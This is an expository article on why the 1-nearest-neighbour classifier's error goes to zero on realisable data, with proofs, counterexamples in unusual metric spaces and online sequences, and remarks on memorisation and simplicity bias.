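# Why the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier's error goes to zero with unlimited data, and what this says about memorisation and simplicity bias

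## The nearest-neighbour rule and the claim about its error

The nearest-neighbour (1-NN) rule is a method of classification, the task of assigning inputs to classes after seeing examples labelled with their correct classes. The rule stores every example and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example. The more general k-NN rule takes a majority vote among the k closest examples. For example, if the three stored emails most like a new message are labelled "spam", "not spam" and "not spam", in order of closeness, the 1-NN rule marks the message as spam, but the 3-NN rule marks it as not spam by two votes to one.

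If the input determines the label, the 1-NN rule's chance of mislabelling a new input goes to zero as the number of examples grows. This holds even though training consists only of storing the examples, with no search for a short description of them.

### The setting

The guarantee assumes that examples come from a probability distribution over pairs (X, Y), where X is a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and Y is a label, 0 or 1. This is the standard model, and Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi use it throughout their 1996 textbook, *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*. The training sample consists of n pairs drawn independently from the distribution. For example, a thousand photographs, each labelled "cat" or "dog", would be a training sample with n = 1000. A classifier is any function from inputs to labels, and its generalisation error is the probability that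 it mislabels a new input from the same distribution. A classifier with a generalisation error of 0.03 mislabels about three in a hundred new photographs.

On some problems no classifier can bring this error to zero. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the example of guessing a person's sex from their height. At 1.70 metres the probability that the person is male might be 0.6, so even the best guess, "male", is wrong 40% of the time. The label probability η(x) is the probability that an input x has label 1, so if label 1 is "male", η(1.70) = 0.6. The best possible classifier outputs 1 where η(x) is above 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. Its probability of error at x is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), and the average of this over all inputs is the Bayes error. If η(x) were 0.6 at every height, the Bayes error would be 40%.

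In other problems, the input fully determines the label. For example, whether a whole number is even depends only on the number. Such data are called realisable. For them, η(x) is 0 or 1 everywhere, except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero, and the Bayes error is zero.

The claim can now take its exact form. Write Lₙ for the generalisation error of the classifier that the 1-NN rule builds from n examples. Lₙ is a random quantity, because a lucky sample gives a better classifier than an unlucky one, so the claim concerns its expected value:

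If the examples come independently from one distribution, and the input determines the label, then E[Lₙ] → 0 as n → ∞.

Devroye and colleagues show that this holds for every realisable distribution on d-dimensional space, whatever the shape of the function that determines the labels, and also for the k-NN rule with any fixed k. Voting therefore doesn't reduce the error in the limit on such data, and at finite n it can increase it. One example has two balls so far apart that any two points in the same ball are closer together than any two points in different balls. Each input is equally likely to fall in either ball, and the label is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The 1-NN rule misclassifies a new input only if all n examples fell in the other ball, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The 3-NN rule misclassifies it if at most one example fell in the same ball as the new input, which has probability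 (n + 1)/2ⁿ. At n = 10, these probabilities are about 0.1% and 1.1%.

### A threshold on the unit interval

A one-dimensional example shows how the error shrinks when the two classes touch. Let the inputs be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the label be 1 from 1/2 upward and 0 below. Only two stored examples determine the learned boundary, the closest one to the left of 1/2, at distance A from it, and the closest one to the right, at distance B. A new input between them gets the label of the nearer one, so the boundary is their midpoint, which is |A − B|/2 away from 1/2. The classifier mislabels inputs between the midpoint and 1/2. Since the inputs are uniform, the probability of landing in that gap equals its length, so the generalisation error is also |A − B|/2.

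To find the average, write |A − B| as A + B − 2 min(A, B). With n uniform examples, the typical gap between neighbours is about 1/n, and the expected values of A and B are each about 1/n. The smaller of the two is the distance from 1/2 to the closest example on either side. A search in both directions covers ground twice as fast, so the expected value of min(A, B) is about 1/(2n). The expected value of |A − B| is therefore about 1/n + 1/n − 1/n = 1/n, and the expected error is half of that, 1/(2n). At n = 100 this comes to 0.5%, and ten times as many examples cut it to a tenth. (All n examples may fall on one side of 1/2, in which case the error is 50%, but the probability of this is 2/2ⁿ and it hardly affects the average.)

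Hatko (2015), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classification of Datasets with a Family of Distances*, works through a less simple case. Half of the probability sits on the single input 0, which has label 0, and the other half is spread evenly over the rest of the interval, where every input has label 1. The rule misclassifies an input at 0 only if no stored example lies there, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. It misclassifies an input elsewhere only if 0 is its nearest stored neighbour, and as the number of stored examples grows, this happens only to inputs closer and closer to 0. The total error is again about 1/(2n). So the error still goes to zero when one class is a single point and inputs of the other class lie arbitrarily close to it.

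### Kinds of consistency

A rule is consistent for a distribution if its error converges to the Bayes error as the sample grows. In the weaker of two versions of consistency, the error converges in probability, which means that for any tolerance ε > 0, the chance that it exceeds the Bayes error by more than ε goes to zero. In the threshold example, the chance that the error exceeds ε is about (1 − 2ε)ⁿ. For ε = 2%, this is 1.7% at n = 100 and 0.03% at n = 200. Devroye and colleagues point out that this weaker version is equivalent to convergence of the expected error, the form used in the claim above.

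Almost sure convergence, or strong consistency, requires that the error converge to the Bayes error with probability one as a single sample keeps growing. The threshold example meets this standard too. The probabilities just given shrink geometrically with n, so their sum over all n is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, it follows that with probability one the error exceeds 2% at only finitely many sample sizes.

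A universally consistent rule is consistent for every distribution, including those in which the label is partly random. The 1-NN rule is not universally consistent, as a second example of Hatko's shows. In this example, the label is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, whatever the input. Always guessing 1 gives the Bayes error, 1/3. The 1-NN rule instead guesses the label of the nearest neighbour, which was drawn independently with the same probabilities. It errs whenever the two labels differ, which happens with probability (1/3)(2/3) + (2/3)(1/3) = 4/9, however much data there is.

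### Two meanings of "realisable"

Much of learning theory uses "realisable" in a narrower sense. The learner picks its classifier from a fixed class of functions, such as those that divide the plane with a straight line, and a problem is realisable if the true function belongs to that class. If points inside a circle have label 1 and points outside it have label 0, the problem is realisable in the sense used here, because position determines the label, but not in the narrower sense for a learner restricted to straight lines.

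von Luxburg and Schölkopf draw the matching distinction for consistency. A learner can be consistent with respect to its class, meaning that its error converges to that of the best function in the class, or it can be Bayes-consistent, meaning that its error converges to that of the best function of any kind. The claim about the 1-NN rule is of the second sort.

The 1-NN rule does not choose from a small class of functions. For any n distinct inputs and any of the 2ⁿ ways to label them, it produces a classifier that reproduces the labels. Arguments that derive good performance from a small function class therefore cannot establish the guarantee for 1-NN. The k-NN rule becomes more restricted as k rises. At k = n, every example votes on every input, so the classifier must either always output 0 or always output 1.

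### The same storage with a different distance

A classifier interpolates its training sample when it fits every training label exactly. The 1-NN rule interpolates realisable data because each stored input is its own nearest neighbour. Memorisation is a separate property. A model memorises when it retains the individual training labels, whether or not they affect its predictions, and the 1-NN rule does this too. In the threshold example with n = 100, the rule keeps 100 labels, but removing 98 of them along with their inputs would not change any prediction.

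A lookup table that stores the same n pairs memorises just as much as the 1-NN rule and fits the training sample just as well. It returns the stored label when a new input exactly matches a stored one, and 0 otherwise. But on the interval from 0 to 1, a new input matches a stored one with probability zero, so the table returns 0 for practically every new input and is wrong on the half that have label 1. Its error is 50% whether n is 100 or 1,000,000.

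The 1-NN rule and the lookup table differ only on inputs they have not stored, where the 1-NN rule uses a distance to extend each label to the inputs around its example. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that learning requires some way to relate the labels of training inputs to those of new inputs, and that any such way involves prior assumptions about how inputs are related, the easiest kind being a distance. They also warn that a learner free to pick from all functions will not become consistent just by minimising its training error. For example, the lookup table already has zero training error, so that error gives no reason to prefer the 1-NN classifier.

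A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the training data. The 1-NN rule is biased toward giving an input the label of the closest example, and the lookup table is biased toward 0. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward functions that are simple by some stated measure, such as the length of the shortest description. If the examples at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have label 0 and those at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have label 1, a learner with this bias would choose a single threshold over a function that switches back and forth between the examples. The 1-NN rule also produces a single threshold here, at 0.5, but without comparing the two functions' descriptions.

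Large neural networks, like the 1-NN rule, can fit their training data exactly, even when experimenters replace the labels with random ones. Yet networks trained on real labels often do well on new inputs, and a common explanation is that training favours simple functions. The 1-NN rule does not search for simple functions, but its error provably goes to zero as the amount of data grows without limit, so it bears on whether generalisation needs a simplicity bias.

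### History

Nearest-neighbour classification began with *Discriminatory Analysis* (Fix and Hodges, 1951), a report for the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine. Fix and Hodges asked how to decide which of two populations an observation comes from when nobody knows the form of either distribution. Existing methods assumed a form, typically the normal distribution, and as far as they knew, nobody before them had done without one. They first considered counting the sample points from each population in a small region around the observation. But a region that is too small holds too few points to count, and one that is too large gives a poor estimate of the densities at the observation. So they proposed to fix the number of points k and widen the region until it held that many. They showed that, if the densities are continuous, the decision agrees in the limit with the best possible one,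 provided that k grows with the sample but more slowly than the sample does.

In 1967 Tom Cover and Peter Hart proved that, under continuity conditions, the limiting error of the 1-NN rule is at most twice the Bayes error. The Bayes error is zero for realisable data, so the 1-NN error also goes to zero wherever their conditions hold. Ten years later Charles Stone proved that the k-NN rule is universally consistent if k grows without limit while k/n goes to zero. Until then nobody had known whether any universally consistent rule existed. Devroye and colleagues credit Stone's paper with essentially establishing the limit of the 1-NN error without Cover and Hart's continuity conditions as well. This version covers every function that could determine the labels in a realisable distribution.

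## Proof that the error goes to zero when the input determines the label

Write f(x) for the label of an input x, X for a new input, and X′ for the stored example closest to X. The 1-NN rule predicts f(X′), so it errs exactly when f(X) and f(X′) differ. Its expected generalisation error is therefore

E[Lₙ] = P(f(X) ≠ f(X′)).

The proof first shows that X′ gets arbitrarily close to X as n grows. It then shows that two inputs this close usually have the same label. The second step is easy when f is constant around almost every input (all inputs except a set with probability zero), and harder when it isn't.

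### The nearest neighbour gets close

The ball of radius r around a fixed input x contains every point within distance r of x. If the ball has probability p, a stored example falls outside it with probability 1 − p. The examples are independent, so all n fall outside it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the chance that the nearest neighbour of x is farther away than r. For p = 1%, this chance is 37% at n = 100 and 0.004% at n = 1,000. It goes to zero as n grows, as long as p is above zero.

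The support of the distribution is the set of points x for which every ball around x has positive probability. The nearest neighbour of any point in the support therefore converges to that point. A new input falls outside the support with probability zero. This is because any point outside the support lies in a ball of probability zero, and that ball contains a smaller one that still contains the point and has a rational radius and a centre with rational coordinates. There are only countably many such rational balls, so those with probability zero have a combined probability of zero, and together they cover everything outside the support.

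The distance between X and X′ therefore goes to zero with probability one, a result known as the Cover–Hart lemma. The convergence has probability one because new examples can never move the nearest neighbour farther away, so once the distance falls below r, it stays there. Bloch (2020), in *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, proves the lemma for any separable metric space, meaning one with a countable set of points that come arbitrarily close to every other point. In d-dimensional space, the points with rational coordinates form such a set.

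The average distance to the nearest example need not go to zero, and for some distributions it is infinite at every n. Devroye and colleagues leave finding one as an exercise. One solution is a distribution on the line for which |X| exceeds t with probability 1/ln t, for every t above e. The nearest of n examples to the point 0 is then farther away than t with probability (1/ln t)ⁿ. This probability falls so slowly as t grows that the average distance is infinite, however large n is. The rest of the proof still holds because it needs only that large distances become rare.

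### Labels that are constant around almost every input

Suppose f is constant on a ball around x. The rule then classifies x correctly whenever the nearest neighbour of x lies in that ball, so it misclassifies x with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that a random input falls in the ball. If almost every input in the support has such a ball, of whatever size, the probability of error goes to zero at almost every input. Since probabilities never exceed 1, the dominated convergence theorem implies that the average over inputs also goes to zero.

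For example, let the inputs be uniform on a square of side 1, and let the label be 1 inside a disc of radius 1/4 at the centre and 0 outside. Every input that isn't exactly on the circle has a ball around it with a constant label, and the circle has area zero, so the error goes to zero. The same conclusion follows from a bound that holds for any r:

E[Lₙ] ≤ P(X is within r of the circle) + P(X′ is farther than r from X).

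The band of points within r of the circle has area πr, which is less than 1% for r = 0.003. With r fixed at that value, the probability that a point's nearest neighbour is more than r away goes to zero as n grows, by the Cover–Hart lemma.

An input that has positive probability on its own eventually appears in the sample with the right label, as the input 0 does in Hatko's example, so it doesn't need a ball with a constant label around it.

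### A fat Cantor set

Some label functions are not constant around almost every input. One example uses a fat Cantor set, which has positive length although it contains no interval. To build it, start with the interval from 0 to 1 and remove an open interval of length 1/4 from the middle. Then remove an interval of length 1/16 from the middle of each of the two remaining pieces, an interval of length 1/64 from the middle of each of the four pieces that now remain, and so on forever. The removed intervals have total length

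1/4 + 2/16 + 4/64 + ... = 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2,

so the set C of points that are never removed also has length 1/2. But C contains no interval, because after m rounds every remaining piece is shorter than 1/2ᵐ.

Let the inputs be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the label be 1 on C and 0 elsewhere. A point outside C lies in a removed interval, where the label is constant. But every ball around a point of C contains part of a removed interval, so the nearest neighbour may have the wrong label however close it is. Since half of all inputs lie in C, the argument from constant labels shows only that the limiting error is at most 1/2. Changing the label on a set of probability zero wouldn't help, because the removed parts of each ball have positive length.

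### Replacing the label function by a continuous one

The general proof replaces f by a continuous function that is close to it on average. By a standard result in measure theory, for any f and any ε > 0, there is a continuous function g with values between 0 and 1 that is zero outside some bounded region and satisfies E|f(X) − g(X)| < ε. For the fat Cantor set C, we can let g equal 1 on C and fall to 0 with slope M from both ends of each gap. When M = 2 × 4¹⁰, or about two million, the average difference between f and g is less than 0.1%.

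Because labels are 0 or 1, |f(X) − f(X′)| equals 1 when the rule errs and 0 when it doesn't, so its expected value is E[Lₙ]. To go from f(X) to f(X′), one can pass through g(X) and g(X′), and the triangle inequality gives

E[Lₙ] ≤ E|f(X) − g(X)| + E|g(X) − g(X′)| + E|g(X′) − f(X′)|.

The term E|f(X) − g(X)| is below ε by the choice of g.

Since g is continuous and is zero outside a bounded region, it is uniformly continuous. This means that for any ε > 0 there is a distance δ such that the values of g at any two points closer than δ differ by less than ε. The term E|g(X) − g(X′)| is therefore at most ε plus the probability that X′ is at least δ from X, and that probability goes to zero by the Cover–Hart lemma.

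This leaves E|g(X′) − f(X′)|, which is the term E|f(X) − g(X)| with the new input X replaced by its nearest neighbour X′. The two inputs X and X′ do not have the same distribution. If the stored examples are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and new inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, then 0.9 is the nearest neighbour 45% of the time and 0.1 is the nearest 15% of the time. If nearest neighbours fell mostly in the small region where f and g differ, this term could be large even though f and g are close on average.

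### Stone's lemma

A lemma of Charles Stone's rules this out. For any function h that is never negative and has a finite expected value,

E[h(X′)] ≤ γ E[h(X)],

where γ is a constant that depends only on the dimension d. With h = |f − g|, the lemma shows that the remaining term is below γε. The expected error is thus at most (2 + γ)ε plus a quantity that goes to zero as n grows. Since ε can be as small as one likes, E[Lₙ] → 0.

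To prove the lemma, split E[h(X′)] according to which stored example is the nearest neighbour. The part for example Xᵢ is the expected value of h(Xᵢ), counted only when Xᵢ is the nearest neighbour of X. Now exchange the names of X and Xᵢ. Both are independent draws from one distribution, so the expected value stays the same, but it is now the expected value of h(X), counted only when X is the nearest neighbour of Xᵢ. Adding up over all i gives

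E[h(X′)] = E[h(X) · N],

where N is the number of stored examples that would have X as their nearest neighbour if X joined the sample. The lemma follows if N can never exceed γ.

On the line, N is at most 2, because only the closest example on each side of X can have X as its nearest neighbour. Any example farther out on the same side is closer to that example than to X.

In higher dimensions, cones take the place of the two sides. Cover the space around X with cones that have their tips at X and are narrow enough that any two points in a cone form an angle of at most 60° as seen from X. Suppose two examples in the same cone lie at distances a < b from X. By the law of cosines, the square of the distance between them is at most

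a² + b² − ab = b² − a(b − a),

which is less than b². The farther example is thus closer to the other example than to X, and again only the closest example in each cone can have X as its nearest neighbour. The number of cones can serve as γ.

Six cones are enough in the plane, where each is a 60° sector. Devroye and colleagues bound the number needed in d dimensions by comparing volumes. They choose points on the unit sphere, each representing a direction, that are all at least 0.52 apart, and add points until no more fit. Cones around these directions cover the space. Balls of radius 0.26 around the chosen points don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1.26, so there are fewer than (1.26/0.26)ᵈ, or about 4.9ᵈ, of them. In three dimensions this allows at most 114 cones.

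Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, consider how many distinct points can share one nearest neighbour. The maximum is 2 on the line and 6 in the plane. If ties count, the six corners of a regular hexagon share its centre as a nearest neighbour, since each corner is as close to the centre as to the adjacent corners. In d dimensions the maximum is at most 3ᵈ − 1, which is 59,048 for d = 10. It has to grow with the dimension because it is at least 2d. The 2d points that lie one unit from the origin along the axes are at least 1.41 from each other, so the origin is the nearest neighbour of them all.

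The error still goes to zero when γ is large, because the dimension is fixed before one chooses ε. It also goes to zero when inputs repeat. The rule then needs a way to break ties between stored examples with the same input, and breaking them at random raises Devroye and Wagner's count by at most 2.

For the fat Cantor set, γ = 2. With the function g of slope two million, E|f(X) − g(X)| is below 0.1% and E|g(X′) − f(X′)| is below 0.2%. The values of g at two points differ by less than 0.1% if the points are less than about half a billionth apart. At n = 10 billion, the nearest neighbour is almost always that close, so the whole bound is about 0.4%. The argument proves convergence but is a poor guide to how much data the rule needs.

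The same proof works for the k-NN rule with a fixed k. That rule errs only if at least one of the k nearest neighbours has the wrong label, so its error probability is at most the sum of the probabilities that each neighbour has the wrong label. The Cover–Hart lemma also holds for the k-th neighbour, and Stone's lemma holds with kγ in place of γ. With more than two classes, one can apply the two-class result to each class against all the others and add the error bounds.

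### A second proof, by averages over small balls

Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gives another short proof, which shows more directly why the rule succeeds on the fat Cantor set. For a fixed input x and any radius a, the probability that the rule misclassifies x is at most the sum of two quantities:

- the probability that the nearest neighbour of x is farther away than a
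- the largest share of wrongly labelled inputs in any ball around x with radius at most a, where "wrongly labelled" means that their label differs from that of x.

The bound holds because the closer a stored example is to x, the more likely it is to be the nearest neighbour. The distribution of the nearest neighbour is therefore a mixture of copies of the input distribution, each restricted to a ball centred at x, with balls of different sizes. If wrong labels are rare in every small ball, they are rare among nearest neighbours that are close to x.

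The Cover–Hart lemma shows that the probability that the neighbour is far away goes to zero. Devroye then uses a theorem on the differentiation of measures, which implies that, for almost every x, the share of wrong labels in a ball around x goes to zero as the ball shrinks, though it may be positive in every ball.

The construction of the fat Cantor set illustrates this. After m rounds of removal, the remaining pieces have a combined length of 1/2 + 1/2ᵐ⁺¹. The set C has length 1/2, split equally among the pieces, so it fills a share 1/(1 + 2⁻ᵐ) of each one. This share is 67% after one round, 97% after five and 99.9% after ten. A typical point of C therefore has points with label 0 arbitrarily close to it, but they make up a smaller and smaller share of the piece around it as m grows.

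Devroye and colleagues describe an example of Cover's in which the two classes are even more closely mixed. With probability 1/2, the input is a random rational number between 0 and 1, drawn so that every rational has positive probability, and its label is 1. Otherwise the input is uniform on the interval, and so irrational with probability one, and its label is 0. Every interval contains inputs from both classes, yet the 1-NN rule learns to tell rational from irrational numbers using only the nearest stored number. Any given rational input eventually has an exact copy in the sample. In a shrinking ball around almost every irrational input, the rationals' share of the probability goes to zero, so the nearest neighbour is usually irrational.

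### The limit when labels are partly random

The same argument gives the limiting error when the input doesn't determine the label. Recall that η(x) is the probability that input x has label 1. The label of the new input X and the label of its neighbour X′ are independent once the two inputs are known, so they differ with probability

η(X)(1 − η(X′)) + (1 − η(X))η(X′).

If η(X′) were equal to η(X), this would be 2η(X)(1 − η(X)). Subtracting one expression from the other leaves (η(X′) − η(X))(1 − 2η(X)), which is never larger in size than |η(X′) − η(X)|. The three-term bound doesn't require f to take only the values 0 and 1, so it also applies to η and shows that E|η(X) − η(X′)| → 0. The expected error of the 1-NN rule therefore converges, for every distribution on d-dimensional space, to

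R = E[2η(X)(1 − η(X))].

To compare R with the Bayes error R*, write A for the smaller of η(X) and 1 − η(X). The Bayes error is the expected value of A. Since η(X)(1 − η(X)) = A(1 − A), the limit is

R = 2E[A] − 2E[A²] = 2R*(1 − R*) − 2Var(A).

A variance is never negative, so R is at most 2R*(1 − R*). In the other direction, A is at most 1/2, so 2A(1 − A) is at least A, and R is at least R*. Together these are the Cover–Hart bounds:

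R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*).

For example, let the inputs be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 with η(x) = x, so that an input of 0.9 has label 1 with probability 90%. The Bayes error is 1/4, and the upper bound is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. The variance of A is 1/48, so R = 3/8 − 2/48 = 1/3, which lies between the two. Devroye and colleagues also give the exact expected error for this example at every sample size,

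E[Lₙ] = 1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)).

The error is 1/2 with one stored example and has already fallen to 34.4% with 10. Nearly all of the remaining excess over the Bayes error comes from copying a single noisy label, and more data doesn't remove this part.

When R* = 0, the upper bound is also zero, so R = 0. This agrees with the formula for R, since η(X)(1 − η(X)) is zero whenever η(X) is 0 or 1.

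### Cover and Hart's conditions

Devroye reports that Cover and Hart required the inputs to have a probability density, and required both the density and η to be continuous almost everywhere. Bloch proves a version in which, with probability one, the input either has positive probability itself or is a point where the densities of both classes are continuous. Under conditions like these, η(X′) converges to η(X) whenever X′ converges to X. The disc in the square meets them because η is discontinuous only on the circle, but the fat Cantor set does not, because η is discontinuous at every point of C.

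Stone's method requires neither a density nor continuity of η, and the inputs may lie on any mixture of single points, curves and regions. But it uses the geometry of d-dimensional space, through the cones. Devroye and colleagues note that the result also holds for the distance from any other norm, with sets of a different shape replacing the cones in the proof. Cover and Hart's argument works in any separable metric space if their continuity conditions hold. Without those conditions, the result can fail in some such spaces, as Pestov (2026) shows in *Universal Consistency of the k-NN Rule in Metric Spaces and Nagata Dimension*.

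### Expected error and almost sure convergence

The proof shows that the expected error E[Lₙ] converges to zero when the input determines the label. This also limits how often a training sample can produce a bad classifier. By Markov's inequality, the probability that Lₙ exceeds a tolerance t is at most E[Lₙ]/t. For example, if the expected error is 0.1%, at most one training sample in ten gives an error above 1%.

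The Cover–Hart lemma shows that the distance from X to X′ converges to zero with probability one, but it doesn't show that the error converges almost surely as a single sample grows. Devroye credits Fritz with a proof that Lₙ converges almost surely to R if no single input has positive probability and η is continuous almost everywhere. This result applies to the disc but not to the fat Cantor set. Devroye's own theorem establishes convergence in probability without the continuity condition.

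The condition that no single input has positive probability matters when labels are random. In an example of Devroye's, every input is the same point, and the rule breaks ties in favour of the earliest example. If the label is 1 with probability 1/3, for example, the rule always predicts the first stored label. Its error is 1/3 if that label was 0 and 2/3 if it was 1. The expected error is 4/9, which agrees with the formula for R, but the error for any given sample never approaches 4/9. This can't happen with realisable data, because all examples at one point have the same label.

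Devroye, Györfi and colleagues (1994) proved in *On the Strong Universal Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimates* that the k-NN rule's error converges almost surely to the Bayes error for every distribution if k meets Stone's conditions. Those conditions require k to grow with the sample size, so the theorem doesn't apply to the 1-NN rule.

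## Conditions the result needs, and counterexamples without them

The proof that the 1-NN error goes to zero relied on the geometry of d-dimensional space and assumed independent examples from the same distribution as the new inputs. With other distances, such as those between curves or strings of text, or with examples gathered in other ways, the error may not go to zero, even when the input determines the label.

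### Averages over small balls

Devroye's proof by averages relied on wrong labels becoming rare in small balls around almost every input. This is a case of the strong Lebesgue–Besicovitch property. A distribution has this property if, for every function f with a finite average size and almost every x, the average of f over a ball around x converges to f(x) as the ball shrinks.

The weak version of the property requires only that, at any one small radius, the average is close to f(x) for most centres x. The exceptional centres may change with the radius. They might make up 1% of inputs at each radius in one range and 0.1% at each radius in a much smaller range, even though every input is exceptional at some radius in each range. The distance to the nearest neighbour differs from input to input, so each input's nearest neighbour could lie at a radius where that input is exceptional.

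In 2006, Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader published a theorem that the k-NN rule is consistent whenever η has the weak property, provided that k grows and k/n goes to zero. Pestov reports that Cérou pointed out a gap in the proof in October 2025: the last step treats the distance to the neighbours as if it were the same for every input. The proof works if η has the strong property, but Pestov gives examples in which the original theorem is false.

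### Nagata dimension

Stone's lemma uses cones to limit how many points can share a nearest neighbour. Nagata dimension expresses a similar limit using only distances. A space has Nagata dimension at most δ if, in any collection of balls where no ball contains the centre of another, no point lies in more than δ + 1 of the balls. A point that lies in several of these balls is closer to each of their centres than any other centre is, so those centres all share it as their nearest neighbour.

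On the line, at most two such balls can share a point, so the dimension is 1. In the plane, five can. If balls of radius 1 are centred on the corners of a regular pentagon whose corners lie one unit from its middle, all five contain the middle, and none contains another's centre because adjacent corners are about 1.18 apart. Six such balls can't share a point, so the plane has dimension 4.

A space is sigma-finite dimensional if it is a union of countably many pieces that each have finite Nagata dimension, counting only balls centred in the piece with radii below some positive limit. An example is the "porcupine", an infinite sequence of segments of length 1 joined at one end. Distance is measured along the segments, so each tip is 1 away from the joint and 2 away from every other tip. Among these points, the joint is the nearest neighbour of infinitely many tips, so the porcupine has infinite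 Nagata dimension. But each segment has dimension 1, so the porcupine is sigma-finite dimensional.

Pestov's theorem concerns separable metric spaces that are also complete, meaning that no limit points are missing. For such a space, these conditions are equivalent:

- The 1-NN rule is consistent for every realisable distribution.
- The limiting 1-NN error is at most twice the Bayes error for every distribution.
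- The k-NN rule is universally consistent when k grows without limit and k/n goes to zero.
- Every distribution has the strong Lebesgue–Besicovitch property.
- The space is sigma-finite dimensional in Nagata's sense.

David Preiss announced the equivalence of the last two conditions in 1983, and Patrice Assouad and Thierry Quentin de Gromard published a detailed proof of the harder direction in 2006. The missing step was to show that the rule fails in every space that isn't sigma-finite dimensional, which Pestov did in a December 2025 paper, revised in June 2026.

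### A distribution on which the rule fails

Pestov's counterexample extends a construction that Preiss made in Hilbert space, where each point is an infinite list of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. This space has infinitely many axes, and the points one unit along each axis all share the origin as their nearest neighbour. The same arrangement exists around every point and at every scale.

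The construction starts with a "heavy" point that is closer to each of m₁ centres than the centres are to each other. Each centre has a ball around it, small enough that every point in the ball is closer to the heavy point than to anything in the other balls. Each ball contains a new heavy point and m₂ much smaller balls in the same arrangement, and so on forever. The heavy points have label 1 and carry half of the probability. The other half is spread evenly over the balls at every stage, so no single point in that half has positive probability. These "light" inputs have label 0, so the distribution is realisable.

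At each stage, we first choose a sample size large enough that the sample almost certainly contains every heavy point of that stage. We then place so many balls around those points that a sample of this size reaches hardly any of them. With 1,000 examples and a million balls, at least 99.9% of the balls contain no example. A new light input therefore almost always lands in an empty ball, and its nearest stored example is the heavy point around which the balls lie.

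At these sample sizes the rule therefore predicts 1 for nearly every input, and its error approaches 1/2. The nearest neighbour still converges to the input, by the Cover–Hart lemma, but its label is often wrong.

### Unusual distances on ordinary spaces

The rule can also fail on inputs that consist of just three numbers. The Heisenberg group is three-dimensional space with a special rule for combining points and a distance based on it. The distance from the origin to (x, y, z) is

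((x² + y²)² + z²)^(1/4).

A step of 0.01 therefore covers a distance of 0.01 along the x-axis but 0.1 along the z-axis. In this space any ball can be covered by a fixed number of balls of half its radius, which is enough for the weak Lebesgue–Besicovitch property. But the space isn't sigma-finite dimensional, so the 1-NN rule fails for some realisable distribution on it. In 2024 Sushma Kumari and Pestov stated that the k-NN rule is universally consistent there, relying on Cérou and Guyader's original theorem. Pestov corrected this in a later paper.

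Such a distance exists even on the real line. It is uniformly equivalent to the usual one, so points close enough under either distance are as close as one likes under the other. Pestov obtains it from a space that R. O. Davies described in 1971. Davies's space carries two measures, with total masses 1/3 and 2/3, that agree on every ball of radius less than 1. Suppose the first measure gives the probability of inputs with label 1 and the second that of inputs with label 0. Then exactly half of the probability in every small ball has label 1, although only a third of the total probability does. Averages over small balls would therefore give η = 1/2 everywhere, but the overall average of η is 1/3.

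Davies's space has the form of a Cantor set, so a copy of it fits inside the line, and its distance extends to the rest of the line. The 1-NN rule depends on which example is closest, and uniformly equivalent distances can rank close examples differently.

### Conditions on the distribution

Pestov's theorem covers all distributions on a space, so where it rules out a general guarantee, the 1-NN rule may still work for a particular distribution. *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces* (Györfi, Pestov and colleagues, 2026) gives a sufficient condition that applies when ties in distance have probability zero. For a point z and a small number u, let S be the set of inputs x for which the ball around x that just reaches z has probability at most u. The probability of S divided by u measures how often z serves as a close neighbour, and this ratio averages 1 over all z. The condition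 is that the average of its square stays bounded as u goes to zero.

Under this condition, the mean squared error of 1-NN prediction goes to zero for any noiseless numerical response with a finite fourth moment. For labels of 0 and 1, the mean squared error is the probability of error, so the result also covers classification. In d-dimensional space, the ratio is at most the number of cones in Stone's lemma.

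Some Gaussian distributions don't meet the condition. Preiss and colleagues constructed one on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, with a set M that has positive probability. M's share of the probability in a ball goes to zero as the ball shrinks, even when the ball is centred in M. Let the label be 1 on M and 0 elsewhere. By the mixture argument in Devroye's proof, almost every input ends up with a nearest neighbour labelled 0, so inputs in M are misclassified and the error converges to the probability of M.

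On the porcupine, the 1-NN rule is consistent for classification but can fail to predict numerical responses. Györfi and colleagues describe a noiseless response for which its mean squared error grows without limit, because points near the joint are nearest neighbours unusually often and the response there is very large. This does less harm in classification, where the loss from a wrong label is at most 1.

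Other rules do not share the failures of plain nearest neighbours. OptiNet, a compressed 1-NN rule, is universally consistent in every separable metric space.

### Inputs that arrive in sequence

In the online setting, inputs arrive one at a time. The rule predicts each label, then receives the correct one and stores it. The rule succeeds if its mistake rate, the share of wrong predictions so far, goes to zero. The inputs need not be independent, and an adversary may choose them.

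Dasgupta and So (2024), in *Online Consistency of the Nearest Neighbor Rule*, give a sequence on which the 1-NN rule errs every time after the first input. The label is 1 from 0 upward and 0 below, and the inputs are

−1/3, 1/9, −1/27, 1/81, ...

The nearest neighbour of each input is the one just before it, which lies on the other side of the threshold. The learned boundary still gets closer and closer to the true one. After ten inputs it is 1/3¹⁰ away, so the classifier would have an error below 0.001% on inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. But it gets the next input wrong, because that input falls between the learned boundary and the true one.

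No sequence of inputs can keep the 1-nearest-neighbour rule's error rate from going to zero if a gap separates the classes. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and any two with different labels are at least 0.1 apart. Cut the interval into 11 equal pieces. Once a piece contains a stored example, any later input in that piece has a nearest neighbour less than 0.1 away, which must have the same label. The rule therefore makes at most 11 mistakes, whatever the order of the inputs. Dasgupta and So show that, in any space that can be covered by finitely many balls of any given radius, a sequence that keeps the error rate from going to zero exists exactly when inputs of different classes can be arbitrarily close.

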